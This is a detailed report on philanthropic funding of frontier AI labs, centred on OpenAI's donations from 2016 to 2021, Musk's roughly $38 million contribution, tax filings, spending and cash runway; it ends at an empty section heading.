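# The role of philanthropic funding in the growth of frontier AI labs

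## Kinds of money and what "decisive" means

Philanthropists supplied some of the earliest money behind today's leading AI companies. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began in December 2015 as a non-profit research group funded by donations. DeepMind (founded in 2010 and now part of Google) and Anthropic (which makes the Claude models) started as companies, but some of their first large investors were better known as philanthropists, several of whom funded research on the dangers of AI. All three labs now rely on corporate or investor money, in amounts few donors could match. Anthropic alone had raised about $141 billion, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

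People disagree sharply about how much the early donations mattered. Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's first donors, told a California jury in 2026 that OpenAI would not exist without him, according to Aaj TV's *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*. A commenter in the online discussion *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat* considered a different gift, a 2017 grant from the foundation Open Philanthropy, and put the chance that OpenAI would never have started without it at "effectively 0%". Both could be right, since they were talking about different sums paid at different times. In much of the wider argument, people likewise use the same words for different kinds of money and different kinds of effect.

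In this report, a frontier lab is an organisation that trains AI models at or near the most capable level of its time. That level and the cost of reaching it have both risen. A few million pounds could start such a lab in 2011, but would cover only a small part of the cost now.

### Gifts, investments, pledges and help in kind

A gift is money or goods given to a charity with no ownership or repayment in return. Foundation grants are gifts. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017), the public write-up of its $30 million grant to OpenAI, states, "This grant is not an investment." The foundation held no equity, so it had no claim on OpenAI's future value. Its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, did take a seat on OpenAI's board, and the write-up gives the partnership, more than the money, as the main reason for the grant. A grant can therefore give the donor influence and still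 be a gift, provided the donor receives no share of the profits or right to be repaid.

A philanthropist's investment is equity bought by a person or body that also gives to charity. Anthropic (2021) announced that it had raised its first $124 million in a round led by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a long-standing donor to AI safety work. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune funds most of Open Philanthropy's grants, also invested. Both received shares, though they may well have cared about Anthropic's mission, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, thanked them for supporting it. If the company did well, they would get their money back many times over and could choose whether to give it away. If an investor accepts worse terms than the market would offer, the difference could be called a subsidy, but nobody can measure it without knowing what terms other investors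 would have demanded.

The same person can be both a donor and an investor. Musk held shares in DeepMind, gave money to OpenAI and later founded a for-profit competitor, xAI. So "Musk's money" and "money from the AI safety community" are not useful categories.

A pledge is a public or private promise to give, which the donor may never pay in full. In its launch announcement, OpenAI (2015) named nine donors, six people and three organisations, and stated that together they had committed $1 billion, but that it expected to spend only "a tiny fraction" of this in the next few years. Ruwitch (2026) reported for NPR that, at the 2026 trial, OpenAI's lawyer pressed Musk on having pledged $1 billion and contributed only $38 million. The $1 billion in the announcement was the whole group's commitment, so unless Musk had separately promised to cover all of it, this comparison sets one donor's payments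 against nine donors' promises.

Musk answered in court that he had given more than cash. In-kind support is help in a form other than money, such as computing time, office space, staff, introductions or a famous name. Musk counted his reputation among his contributions, and believed that the total, including money and intangibles, exceeded $100 million. An accountant can enter donated computers alongside cash because they have a market price. Reputation has none, so the $62 million or more between Musk's two figures is his own valuation of his help. But Musk also testified that he recruited Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's first research director, from Google, and one such hire could easily matter more to a new lab than several million dollars. It makes sense to count such help when asking what made a difference, but to leave it out of any sum of dollars given.

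### How five labs got their first money

Of the five American and British labs below, only OpenAI began as a charity funded by gifts.

| Lab | First money | What the funders received | Gift to the lab? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind (now Google DeepMind) | Share sales from 2011; Google bought the company in 2014 | Shares | None known |
| Meta's AI group (FAIR) | Facebook's own funds, from late 2013 | Facebook owned the lab outright | None known |
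| OpenAI | Donations to a new non-profit, from 2015 | No ownership | Yes |
| Anthropic | Share sale of $124 million, 2021 | Shares | None known |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | Share sales, 2023 | Shares | None known |

The evidence behind the rows is uneven. For DeepMind, the source is a blog post that reconstructs the company's share ownership. *Two great recent startup stories* (2025) gives a first round of £2 million in February 2011 and two larger rounds before the sale to Google. For xAI, the source is a securities filing from December 2023. *Elon Musk seeks to raise $1 billion for xAI* (Wagner, 2023) reported from the filing that the company had raised nearly $135 million from equity investors towards a target of $1 billion.

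Meta's row is partly inference. Drobnis (2013), in *Facebook creating new Research Lab in Artificial Intelligence*, reproduced the announcement of the lab by Yann LeCun, its first director, and Meta's *Celebrating 10 years of FAIR* (2023) recounts how Mark Zuckerberg went to a research conference to recruit for it. Neither gives a budget, but a research department inside a large, profitable company has no obvious need of donors. Drobnis adds that LeCun was also a lead investigator on a data-science collaboration between two charitable foundations, Moore and Sloan, but charitable funding for that work is not a gift to Meta's lab.

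No gifts to the four companies are known, but it is hard to prove that nobody ever made one. Gifts to companies are rare because donors in the United States get no charitable tax deduction for them.

The phrase "public benefit corporation" causes confusion here, but money paid for shares in one is investment, however public-spirited its charter. Such a company has shareholders, and its directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside the owners' returns. Anthropic is one, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the public, sets out this duty on its opening pages. xAI was one too but had dropped the status by May 2024, according to Quartz.

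OpenAI has changed its legal structure twice. In 2019 the non-profit created a capped-profit subsidiary, which could take investors but limited their returns, at first to 100 times their investment. That subsidiary became a public benefit corporation in October 2025, with the original charity, now the OpenAI Foundation, holding 26%, according to Murray and Andhov (2026) in *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*. The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure* grouped all three companies as benefit corporations before that conversion, when OpenAI was still a non-profit with a capped-profit subsidiary.

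### Counterfactual, replaceability and attribution

The counterfactual is what would have happened if a given sum had not been provided, so one has to specify the sum. Removing a single donor's cheque in 2017 is a much smaller change to history than removing every gift OpenAI ever received, and it leaves the other donors able to respond. The two cases therefore need separate answers.

Replaceability depends on how likely someone else was to supply the missing money and, as people tend to forget, on what terms. The commenter on the Open Philanthropy grant, who had looked back at correspondence from 2016 and talked to Karnofsky, thought that without the grant OpenAI would most likely have run short of cash sooner, and so brought forward its next fundraising and its for-profit arm. The commenter also thought the first donors might have promised more instead. Either way, someone would have replaced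 the $30 million, but only the first outcome would have made OpenAI a different kind of organisation sooner.

Attribution means dividing the credit for a result among its contributors. It is a separate question from counterfactual impact, which is the difference a contribution made compared with what would have happened without it, and the two can give very different numbers. If a lab cannot open without both of two donors, each gets 100% of the counterfactual credit, for a total of 200%. Attributed shares have to add up to 100%, so someone must choose a rule for splitting them, such as by dollars or by how early and how risky each contribution was. In The Decoder's *Elon Musk calls himself a fool for giving OpenAI $38 million*, Musk describes the money as "essentially free funding" for what became an $800 billion company. His testimony conflated the attribution question of how much of the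 $800 billion to credit to the $38 million with the counterfactual question of whether OpenAI would have existed without it.

### Four senses of "decisive"

Money was decisive if, without it, the outcome would have differed in at least one of these respects:

- Existence. The lab would never have opened, or would have closed before it found other money.
- Speed. The lab would have reached the same results later.
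- Rank. The lab would have held a different place among its rivals.
- Legal form and aims. The lab would have had different owners, different duties or a different purpose.

Existence is the hardest of these standards to meet. Funding that meets it also affected the lab's speed and rank, because a lab that never opened would have neither. Speed is the easiest to meet. Almost any sum changes the pace of research somewhat, so a claim about speed means little unless it gives a length of time. Money that speeds up every lab equally doesn't change their ranking, because rank also depends on what rivals were doing, which donors don't control.

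Suppose a donor gives $10 million to a charitable lab that is second in its field, with the third-place lab a year behind it. Without the gift, investors would have put in the same amount six months later, on condition that the lab became a company. The gift decided the lab's legal form and saved it six months, but the lab would have survived and kept second place without it. If the third-place lab were only four months behind, the same gift would also have decided rank. If a second donor had been ready to give the money at once on the same terms, the gift would not have been decisive in any sense. Because the answer depends on these circumstances, nobody can tell from the size of a gift whether it was decisive.

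Whether a gift or investment was decisive can't be judged by its share of all the money a lab ever raised. Anthropic's first $124 million is less than a tenth of 1% of the roughly $141 billion in Mowshowitz's total, but a lab has to get through its first year before it can raise the rest.

### The evidence and who supplies it

Three kinds of evidence bear on these questions, and the people who supply each have some stake in the answer.

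Financial records are the most reliable evidence. They include Form 990 (the yearly return in which a US charity reports its income, spending and assets to the tax authority), company registers and securities filings. For example, Pulse's *Peter Thiel's fund owned more shares than DeepMind's cofounders* uses DeepMind's annual return on the British register to show that Thiel's firm, Founders Fund, held 4,490,487 of 16,406,358 shares, or about 27%, when Google bought DeepMind. The labs prepare these documents themselves, but false figures carry legal penalties, so the numbers deserve more trust than the surrounding prose, especially in a document like Anthropic's S-1, which exists to sell shares. Records can still be incomplete. If a donor gives through a donor-advised fund (an account at a public charity from which the donor recommends grants), the recipient's filings may name only the fund.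 Financial records also can't establish what would have happened without the money.

Statements by labs and donors help explain motives and events, but the people making them often have a stake in the account. Musk testified as a donor, as the plaintiff trying to undo OpenAI's restructuring, and as the founder of a competitor. Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* reports that he conceded under questioning that xAI, as a for-profit company, carries the same safety risk he attributed to for-profits. His case looked stronger the more OpenAI owed to him, and his claim to have "provided all of the initial funding" is hard to reconcile with an announcement that named eight other donors (though the announcement is evidence of promises, not payments). OpenAI had an interest in making his contribution look small in court, but in making its funding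 look large in 2015, when it was trying to hire researchers away from much richer companies. The verdict did not settle whose account was right because, as Murray and Andhov explain, the jury decided only that Musk had sued too late.

Open Philanthropy's grant page is useful because it dates from 2017, before anyone knew how OpenAI would turn out. But OpenAI's staff reviewed it before publication, and it discloses close personal ties between Karnofsky and people connected with OpenAI.

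Counterfactual arguments are the only evidence that directly addresses whether funding was "decisive", but they are also the weakest evidence, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the money. People's interests can also favor opposite conclusions. A donor suing for a share of the credit gains from having been indispensable. A donor who worries about having hastened a dangerous technology has reason to believe the lab would have managed anyway, and critics of the gift have reason to doubt it. The estimate of "effectively 0%" came from someone who had discussed the grant with the person responsible for it. It is probably correct about whether OpenAI needed the grant to start, since OpenAI had been running for fifteen months when the grant was announced. One reply in the same discussion asked instead whether OpenAI, without the $30 million, would have achieved enough to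 persuade Microsoft to invest $1 billion before its cash ran out. The first commenter's side answered that OpenAI would have needed only enough success to raise another $30 million, at whatever valuation it could get, which is a much lower bar.

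## How much OpenAI was given

OpenAI's tax filings show that it received about $133 million in gifts from 2016 to 2021, about 13% of the $1 billion announced at its launch. The public filings don't name the donors, and for years estimates of Elon Musk's contribution ranged from almost nothing to $100 million or more, until evidence in his lawsuit put it at about $38 million.

### Where the $1 billion came from

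Co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman initially planned to raise a much smaller sum, $100 million, according to OpenAI's (2024) public reply to Musk's first lawsuit. Altman was still thinking on that scale in October 2015, two months before the launch. He emailed Musk that month to suggest starting with a $100 million commitment by Musk, and asked whether Musk could donate an additional $30 million over the next five years, according to a list of trial exhibits, *Evidence exhibits elon musk sam altman openai trial* (2026). Altman also hoped to sign up Bill Gates within a week, but expected Mark Zuckerberg to stay out because Facebook had its own AI lab. Neither Gates nor Zuckerberg was among the nine donors OpenAI named in December.

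In an email that OpenAI later published, Musk argued for a figure well above $100 million "to avoid sounding hopeless". He proposed announcing a $1 billion funding commitment and added, "I will cover whatever anyone else doesn't provide."

The $1 billion figure was originally chosen for OpenAI's public announcement. It may never have been the sum of nine separate pledges, and there is no known public breakdown by donor. Musk's offer to cover any shortfall probably allowed the founders to call it a commitment.

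OpenAI has described the pledge in two ways during the same lawsuit. In its April 2025 counterclaims, OpenAI (2025) alleged that Musk personally had "pledged $1 billion in donations". In a motion that October, OpenAI (2025) returned to the wording of the launch announcement, in which the donors together had committed the money. The email supports a reading between these two, in which one donor promised to top up everyone else's gifts until they reached $1 billion. Musk more or less accepted this at the 2026 trial, where he told the court he had said he would commit "up to a billion dollars", according to the live-blog entry *I did say that I would commit up to a billion dollars* (2026).

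That makes the OpenAI lawyer's comparison in court, between $1 billion promised and $38 million paid, fairer than the launch announcement alone would suggest. It is still slightly too harsh, because Musk had offered to cover only what others didn't give. The other donors gave about $95 million, so he paid about 4% of the roughly $905 million left for him to cover.

It is harder to say whether Musk broke a promise. The passage OpenAI published contains no deadline, and OpenAI had announced that it expected to spend very little of the money in its first few years. Musk testified that he stopped his quarterly donations because he had lost confidence in OpenAI's leaders. The leaders say he withheld the money during an argument over who would control a planned for-profit company. In both accounts, this happened in 2017, less than two years after the launch, when few people would have expected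 OpenAI to have received the full billion.

OpenAI collected a third more than the $100 million that co-founders Altman and Brockman had originally hoped to raise.

### What arrived each year

A US charity reports the gifts and grants it received during the year on the contributions line of its Form 990. The amounts in the table come from *Openai Inc*, a page in the database of charity tax returns run by the news organisation ProPublica.

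| Year | Contributions reported | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $13,784,637 | $13.8 million |
| 2017 | $33,228,555 | $47.0 million |
| 2018 | $49,917,797 | $96.9 million |
| 2019 | $33,580,000 | $130.5 million |
| 2020 | $2,661,461 | $133.2 million |
| 2021 | $3,066 | $133.2 million |

In its October 2025 motion, OpenAI gave the same total, about $133.2 million, for 2016 to 2020. Adding 2021 doesn't change the rounded total, but the total through 2024 is $138.2 million because OpenAI reported another $5.0 million in 2023. That money came after ChatGPT launched, too late to help build it, so $133.2 million is the better figure for the period when OpenAI depended on donors.

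It is also consistent with what OpenAI published in 2024, before the case had produced much evidence. OpenAI said then that its non-profit had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors.

OpenAI received almost two-thirds of the money in 2018 and 2019. Donations were highest in 2018, the year Musk left the board. He had already stopped his quarterly payments by then. Donations nearly stopped after 2019, the year OpenAI set up its capped-profit company and began taking money from investors.

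The forms also cover only the charity, which handed its work to the new company in 2019. According to a January 2026 court order by Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers (FindLaw, *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*), OpenAI moved all its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property to the company. The charity's reported expenses then fell from $51.5 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019. Anyone who read the later returns as accounts of the whole lab would wrongly conclude that it had almost shut down in 2019, the year Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in it.

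Total revenue is a poor substitute for the contributions line. In 2019 OpenAI's revenue was $31.9 million, less than the $33.6 million it received in contributions, because it also reported negative $2.6 million in "other revenue". The yearly amounts can also differ from the cash received that year, because a charity that uses accrual accounting records a firm promise as income when the donor makes it. ProPublica also warns that its data may not reflect amended returns. None of this is likely to change the total much, but it makes the exact difference between one year and the next less reliable.

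Charities include donated goods on the contributions line, but not donated services or the free use of premises or equipment. According to the judge's order, Microsoft gave OpenAI discounted computing power in 2016 in exchange for being named as a sponsor. OpenAI's $133.2 million probably does not include the value of that discount, which was not purely a gift because Microsoft got publicity in return.

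### The donors

The launch announcement named six people as donors: Musk, Altman, Brockman, Reid Hoffman (a co-founder of LinkedIn), Jessica Livingston (a co-founder of the startup investor Y Combinator) and the investor Peter Thiel. It also named three organisations: Amazon Web Services (which rents out computing power), the Indian technology company Infosys, and YC Research (a non-profit connected with Y Combinator).

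Open Philanthropy joined in 2017 with its $30 million grant. In February 2018, OpenAI (2018) announced more donors:

- Jed McCaleb, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur
- Gabe Newell, the head of the video game company Valve
- Michael Seibel, a senior figure at Y Combinator
- Jaan Tallinn, who later led Anthropic's first funding round
- the athletes Ashton Eaton and Brianne Theisen-Eaton

The same announcement thanked Hoffman for "significantly increasing his contribution" but gave no amounts for anyone. Hoffman's money mattered partly because it had covered salaries and running costs while Musk was withholding payments.

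OpenAI said in the announcement that it was broadening its base of funders to pay for more people and computing power, and its tax filings suggest that it succeeded. Contributions rose by half in 2018, to $49.9 million. Musk was by then paying only for the office, at a few million dollars a year, so other donors must have given more than $40 million of that.

If Open Philanthropy paid its $30 million grant in full, that grant and Musk's $38 million make up about half of the $133.2 million. Other donors gave the remaining $65 million or so. Musk was probably the largest single donor, because anyone who gave more would have had to supply nearly 60% of that remainder. In the order, the judge described him only as one of the largest.

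### Why Musk's name was missing from the filings

The absence of Musk's name from the public copies of OpenAI's tax returns is weak evidence that he gave little, as the route his money took shows. US law lets charities like OpenAI withhold donors' names from those copies. Before the trial, some people on an online forum couldn't find Musk in the filings and suspected that he had given little or nothing. Others replied that OpenAI had publicly thanked several donors whose names were also missing.

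When OpenAI opened, the tax authority had not yet recognised it as a charity, so it used a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that accepts tax-deductible gifts for a new project and passes the money on. The sponsor was YC.org, part of the Y Combinator network, and the judge found that Musk sent his first donations there on OpenAI's instructions. Anyone who saw YC among OpenAI's funders could easily have thought the money came from Altman, who worked at Y Combinator, or from the accelerator itself.

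Once OpenAI had charitable status, Musk gave through donor-advised funds run by the investment firms Vanguard and Fidelity. Each fund owned the money once he paid it in and had no legal duty to follow his advice, so even an unredacted copy of OpenAI's tax return might not contain his name.

In its October 2025 motion, OpenAI argued that Musk "did not make any cash donations to OpenAI" and so had no right to sue over how it used the money. The judge wrote that he could sue even though he had donated through intermediaries, and noted that neither side had identified any case in which YC.org or a fund had failed to pass his money on when directed. FindLaw's copy of the order lists about $38 million in donations among facts that are undisputed unless otherwise noted.

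OpenAI was correct that, as a matter of legal ownership, the money had stopped being Musk's before OpenAI received it. But the judge's approach makes more sense for working out who funded the lab, because Musk chose OpenAI and the intermediaries did what he advised. OpenAI itself had credited him with up to $45 million in 2024, when it had no legal reason to do otherwise. Anyone adding up the gifts has to avoid counting the same money twice, since a single $5 million donation can appear as a gift to Fidelity's fund and again as a gift to OpenAI.

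At the trial, Musk's money manager, Jared Birchall, went through a summary of about 60 donations to OpenAI. He testified that Musk had directed them and that he had helped carry out all of them, according to the live-blog entry *Birchall testifies about Musk’s contributions to OpenAI*. Public filings could not have provided such a list. The summary came from Musk's side, but OpenAI had little reason to let him exaggerate, and his total is below the upper limit OpenAI published in 2024.

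The filings were still useful for testing claims about how much Musk gave, because no donor can have given more than the total. They rule out $1 billion and make $100 million very hard to believe. If Musk had given $100 million by 2021 and Open Philanthropy had given $30 million, only about $3 million would have come from Hoffman, Newell, Tallinn, McCaleb and everyone else combined.

### Four figures for one donor

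Musk is the source of the $100 million figure. In a tweet reported by Fortune (2023), he complained that a "non-profit to which I donated ~$100M" had become a company worth $30 billion. Two months later, he lowered his estimate to around $50 million in a television interview with CNBC. The blog post *Musk v. Altman* (2026) gives $44 million for the years 2016 to 2020, which fits OpenAI's "less than $45M". At the trial, Bloomberg Government reported, he gave the figure as $38 million "in strict monetary terms". He later explained that the larger figure included his reputation and other help, but this doesn't make the tweet accurate, because it described the $100 million as a donation.

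Of the four figures, $38 million is by far the best supported, because it can be broken down into payments. According to the judge's order, Musk paid $12.7 million towards OpenAI's office rent between September 2016 and September 2020. Almost all the rest came in quarterly donations of $5 million, which the order dates to "2016 to 2017". Two full years of those would come to $40 million, more than his total, so he can't have donated every quarter. Subtracting the rent leaves about $25 million, enough for five donations. Courthouse News' *Musk testimony continues in OpenAI fight* likewise described quarterly payments lasting about a year. Five donations would also explain the length of Birchall's list. If Musk paid the rent monthly, he would have made about 49 rent payments, for a total of 54, close to the 60 or so in the summary.

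A third of Musk's giving was therefore rent. The order describes it as money to pay for space that OpenAI leased, though people sometimes call it a gift in kind. The order includes it in the $38 million that went through YC.org and the donor-advised funds. It was about as useful as cash, because OpenAI would otherwise have had to pay the rent from its other donations.

The cars are a better example of giving in kind. Musk offered free Teslas to Ilya Sutskever and several colleagues. These would be charitable gifts if Musk gave them to OpenAI and it passed them on, but not if he gave them directly to the researchers. Lopatto and Robertson (2026), reporting live from the courtroom, described a document in which an OpenAI official confirmed to Musk the values of four donated Teslas. The two sides had agreed before the trial that the donation was to OpenAI, which contradicted what Musk had told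 the jury that day.

The four cars would have to have cost more than $1 million each to explain the $6 million difference between $44 million and $38 million, and none of the trial evidence described here accounts for the gap. The higher figure could include gifts that the later count left out, or it could be a rough estimate that Musk's side corrected once it had to produce records. In either case, $38 million is the better figure for cash, since Musk stated it under oath and had good reason to make it as large as the evidence allowed.

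### Musk's share of the total

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million, or 29% of the $133.2 million it received from 2016 to 2021. His lawyers put the $38 million at 60% of OpenAI's seed funding, the first money a new company raises. The German broadcaster DW reported that in January 2026 they filed a claim for up to $134 billion in damages, supported by a valuation from the economist C. Paul Wazzan, who described the $38 million as early financing.

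If Musk's $38 million was 60% of the seed funding, the seed funding was about $63 million. OpenAI's running total was $47.0 million at the end of 2017 and passed $63 million in 2018, before Musk had paid the full $38 million. According to the judge's order, he gave just under $10 million, all for office space, after he left the board in February 2018. The 60% figure therefore counts rent he paid in 2019 and 2020 as part of a total that OpenAI had reached in 2018.

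The 60% may still be right as a share of what OpenAI received in 2016 and 2017. Excluding the later rent, Musk gave about $28 million before he resigned, and OpenAI received $47.0 million in those two years.

| Musk's gifts | Gifts from all donors | Years covered by the total | Musk's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $38 million | $133.2 million | 2016 to 2021 | 29% |
| About $28 million | $47.0 million | 2016 and 2017 | About 60% |
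| Just under $10 million | $86.2 million | 2018 to 2021 | About 11% |
| $38 million | $63 million, implied by his lawyers' percentage | Unclear | 60% |

These dates are approximate because YC.org or a donor-advised fund could hold money for weeks before it reached OpenAI, and because the calculation uses the end of 2017 as the date of Musk's departure, which was in February 2018. Moving about a million dollars from one period to the other would change the 60% figure by only about two percentage points.

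Musk supplied most of OpenAI's money in its first two years and only a small part of it afterwards, so both sides in the lawsuit could choose a true percentage that suited them. The 60% figure is more relevant to whether OpenAI would have survived those two years. To judge how much of its work he paid for before investors took over, 29% is better, though even that includes rent he paid after Microsoft had invested.

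Musk has made a stronger claim than his lawyers did. According to Robertson (2026), he once texted Altman, "I provided almost all the seed, A and B round funding." Series A and B are the investment rounds that follow a company's seed round, and a charity doesn't have them. If he meant everything OpenAI raised before Microsoft's investment, the claim is far from true. It is closest to true for 2016. In September 2017 Musk threatened to stop funding OpenAI, so if he had made five consecutive quarterly payments by then, at least two of them fell in 2016. Those two would have totaled $10 million, in a year when OpenAI reported $13.8 million from all its donors.

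## What the gifts paid for and when they ran short

OpenAI spent about $91 million from 2016 to 2018, nearly all of it from donors. The money paid for its early research, including its first GPT language model, but OpenAI ended each of those years with enough cash to cover less than five months of spending. Computing costs were growing much faster than donations, and by 2019 OpenAI had turned to investors.

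### Where the money went

The yearly totals below come from ProPublica. Most of the breakdown comes from Civic Intelligence's copies of the charity's tax returns for 2018 (*Openai Foundation Fka Openai Inc*) and 2016. The 2017 computing bill comes from EncycloReader, which copies Wikipedia, and the 2019 split comes from the prior-year column of OpenAI's *Form 990* (2021).

| Year | Total spending | Pay | Cloud computing | Everything else |
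|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $11.2 million | $7.1 million (63%) | $2.3 million (21%) | $1.9 million (16%) |
| 2017 | $28.7 million | $15.8 million (55%) | $7.9 million (28%) | $5.0 million (17%) |
| 2018 | $51.5 million | $15.4 million (30%) | $30.6 million (59%) | $5.6 million (11%) |
| 2019 | $3.3 million | $0.6 million | No separate figure | $2.7 million |

The 2019 row covers only OpenAI's charity, after its staff and research had moved to the new company. The charity reported negative $1.3 million for ordinary salaries that year, possibly because the company reimbursed it for wages.

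Pay was the largest cost in the first two years. Sutskever's $1.9 million in 2016, which included a $1 million bonus, was more than a quarter of that year's pay bill. OpenAI was competing for researchers with Google and Facebook but, as a charity, had no shares to offer. Altman partly made up for this himself. He testified that he gave early employees equity interests he held, worth "a multiple of" the $3.75 million he donated, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). The pay column therefore understates the cost of assembling the team.

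By 2018 OpenAI's biggest cost was cloud computing (renting other companies' computers), which had risen 13-fold in two years. Total pay fell slightly between 2017 and 2018, partly because some of the highest salaries came down. Sutskever's dropped from $749,000 to $175,000.

Much of the computing money probably went to Google, which owned the rival lab that OpenAI's founders most wanted to match. According to EncycloReader, OpenAI rented from Google 128,000 ordinary processors and 256 GPUs, the chips best suited to training AI, for several weeks in the summer of 2018. That December, Altman told Musk he was working on a deal to move OpenAI's computing from Google to Microsoft.

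### The research that donors paid for

Most of that rented hardware trained a system to play Dota 2, a video game played by two teams of five. An early version beat one of the world's best players one-on-one on 11 August 2017. In 2018 a full team of AI players beat a human team ranked in the top 0.05%. Donors also paid for OpenAI Gym, a 2016 toolkit for testing AI systems that learn by trial and error, and for a robot hand that learned to handle objects.

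The Dota work, which donations funded, persuaded the founders that donations would not be enough. In June 2017 Sutskever reported that each experiment on the simple one-on-one game already used more than 1,000 processor cores, and that the five-player game would need experiments at least ten times larger. In its April 2025 counterclaims against Musk, OpenAI said the general lesson was that more computing power kept improving performance, seemingly without limit.

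GPT-1, the first in the series of language models behind ChatGPT, came out in mid-2018, when OpenAI had almost no income except gifts. It seems to have been a minor project at the time. When OpenAI filed its 2018 return in November 2019, it still didn't mention GPT-1 among the year's accomplishments, though it described the Dota system and the robot hand, according to Civic Intelligence's copy.

Donors probably paid for most of the work on GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in February 2019, a month before it announced its capped-profit company. Investors may have paid for part of it, since OpenAI had registered the company in September 2018, but Altman was already reporting "fast progress on language" that December. GPT-3 came out in June 2020, almost a year after Microsoft agreed to invest.

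The tax returns don't break down computing costs by project, so they don't show how much of the donors' money went into language models. It was probably a small share, given the scale of the computing rented for Dota.

### How the money ran short

OpenAI had little in reserve from the start. In 2016 Altman lent it $3.75 million for operations, according to Civic Intelligence's copy of that year's tax return. The return also lists a non-cash gift of $3,784,637, exactly the loan plus the $34,637 OpenAI recorded in interest, so he apparently forgave the loan within the year. The other gifts in 2016 totaled exactly $10 million, equal to two of Musk's quarterly payments.

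The founders' plans then outgrew this income. In emails published by OpenAI (2024), Sutskever told Musk in July 2017 that OpenAI should go from 600 GPUs to 5,000 as soon as possible. He estimated that they would cost up to $12 million to buy and up to $6 million to run over the next year. The upper estimates total $18 million, more than 60% of what OpenAI spent in 2017. He also wanted to increase the staff from 55 to 120 by January 2019. OpenAI rented computers and seems never to have bought the GPUs, since all the equipment it owned at the end of 2018 had cost only $1.9 million.

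After the Dota victory in August, Musk wrote that it was time for OpenAI's next step. The founders agreed that this meant a for-profit company but spent the following weeks arguing over who would control it. Musk's quarterly payments of $5 million stopped around this time. A year of these payments came to $20 million, equal to 70% of OpenAI's spending in 2017.

Accounts differ on when Musk stopped paying. The AI Report's *Elon Musk Testifies About 2017 OpenAI Power Struggle and Funding Halt*, which summarises other outlets, says he stopped months before the talks about control. The Mendocino Voice reported Altman's testimony that Musk cut off the donations after he didn't get his way. The best evidence is an email from Musk's money manager, Birchall, quoted in AIChief's *We are now hearing about the pause in quarterly donations*. Birchall wrote that something was ready to go out when he learned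 that "funding would be on pause until they came to terms". That places the pause during the talks. It also suggests that Musk was using the money as a bargaining tool, which is unlikely if he had stopped paying months earlier for other reasons.

The talks collapsed on 20 September 2017, when Sutskever and Brockman emailed Musk that his terms could give him absolute control of a very powerful technology. Nine minutes later, Musk replied that discussions were over and that he would not fund OpenAI until they made a firm commitment to stay. He kept paying the office rent, but that was a small part of OpenAI's costs.

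Without the quarterly payments, OpenAI relied on Hoffman's donations and borrowed money. At the end of 2017 it owed $3.0 million to an officer, director or similar insider, whom the return doesn't name. (Civic Intelligence lists this loan among OpenAI's assets, but the totals add up only if it was a debt.) OpenAI no longer owed the money a year later.

Musk left the board in February 2018. Altman testified that the departure raised questions about whether OpenAI could raise money without Musk. OpenAI aimed to collect $100 million in donations that year and received just under $50 million, according to the live-blog entry *Musk suspended his quarterly donations in 2017*. The major donors it lists include Newell, Amazon Web Services, foundations belonging to Hoffman and Moskovitz, and Alameda Research, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency trading firm.

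Even $50 million overstates how well the campaign went. OpenAI explained in *Schedule O*, a supplement to its 2018 return, that $20 million of this was a 2017 pledge that the donor paid a year later. OpenAI's audited accounts count that pledge in 2017 and show revenue of only $30 million for 2018. On that basis, giving fell after Musk's departure, although it had appeared to rise: donors promised about $53 million in 2017 and little more than half as much in 2018.

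### How many months of cash OpenAI had

Altman told the jury in 2026 that OpenAI had been running "on a shoestring", with "an extremely short runway of cash", meaning it had little time before its money ran out. As a defendant, Altman had an interest in this account because it made Musk look like a donor who had endangered the charity he now claimed to protect, and made the later search for investors look unavoidable.

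The tax returns make it possible to check this because they give OpenAI's cash at the end of each year. Dividing that cash by average monthly spending gives the runway, or how long the cash would have lasted if no more money had come in. At the end of 2017, OpenAI had $6.8 million and had been spending about $2.4 million a month, so its runway was 2.9 months. It was about to spend much more, so the last column uses the following year's spending instead.

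| End of year | Cash | Runway at that year's spending | Runway at the next year's spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $1.9 million | 2.0 months | 0.8 months |
| 2017 | $6.8 million | 2.9 months | 1.6 months |
| 2018 | $19.2 million | 4.5 months | Not comparable |

These figures support Altman. Without the $3.0 million loan, OpenAI would have started 2018 with less than one month's cash at the rate it went on to spend. But with both the loan and the $20 million pledge, its cash would have lasted about six months, so OpenAI was probably not as close to closing as its bank balance suggests. The return doesn't give the date in 2018 when the donor paid.

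OpenAI's runway was also slightly shorter at the end of 2016, when Musk was still donating, than at the end of 2017. OpenAI relied on new donations to keep operating throughout its charity years and never built up savings, which is the main reason losing Musk's payments was dangerous.

OpenAI's budget was a "shoestring" compared with that of DeepMind, which according to EncycloReader had expenses of $442 million in 2017, about 15 times OpenAI's. The word fits less obviously given that OpenAI increased its spending by 80% in 2018. The lab responded to the shortage by looking for more money rather than cutting back.

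On 17 December 2018, Altman told Musk in an email that OpenAI "should have enough for the next ~2 years even with aggressive growth", which fits badly with the testimony. Two years at the 2018 rate of spending would have cost $103 million, more than five times the cash the charity had two weeks later. Altman must have been counting money that was still to come or that the new company already held, presumably from investors. He also had a reason to sound confident, because he was writing to a former donor who planned to pursue AI at Tesla.

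The charity itself had little to spare, despite holding $19.2 million in cash. Its balance sheet also lists $15.3 million in deferred revenue, money it had received but couldn't yet count as income. After all its debts and other obligations were subtracted, it had $2.2 million left, enough for about two weeks of spending.

### Why donations couldn't keep up

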